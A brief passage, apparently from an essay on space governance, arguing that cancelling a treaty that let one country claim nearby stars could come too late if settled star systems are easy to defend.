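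A cancellation can also come too late. If a treaty let one country claim half the nearby stars in 2060, voiding it in 2080 would not bring back the ships. If star systems are easy to defend, nobody could make the settlers leave.
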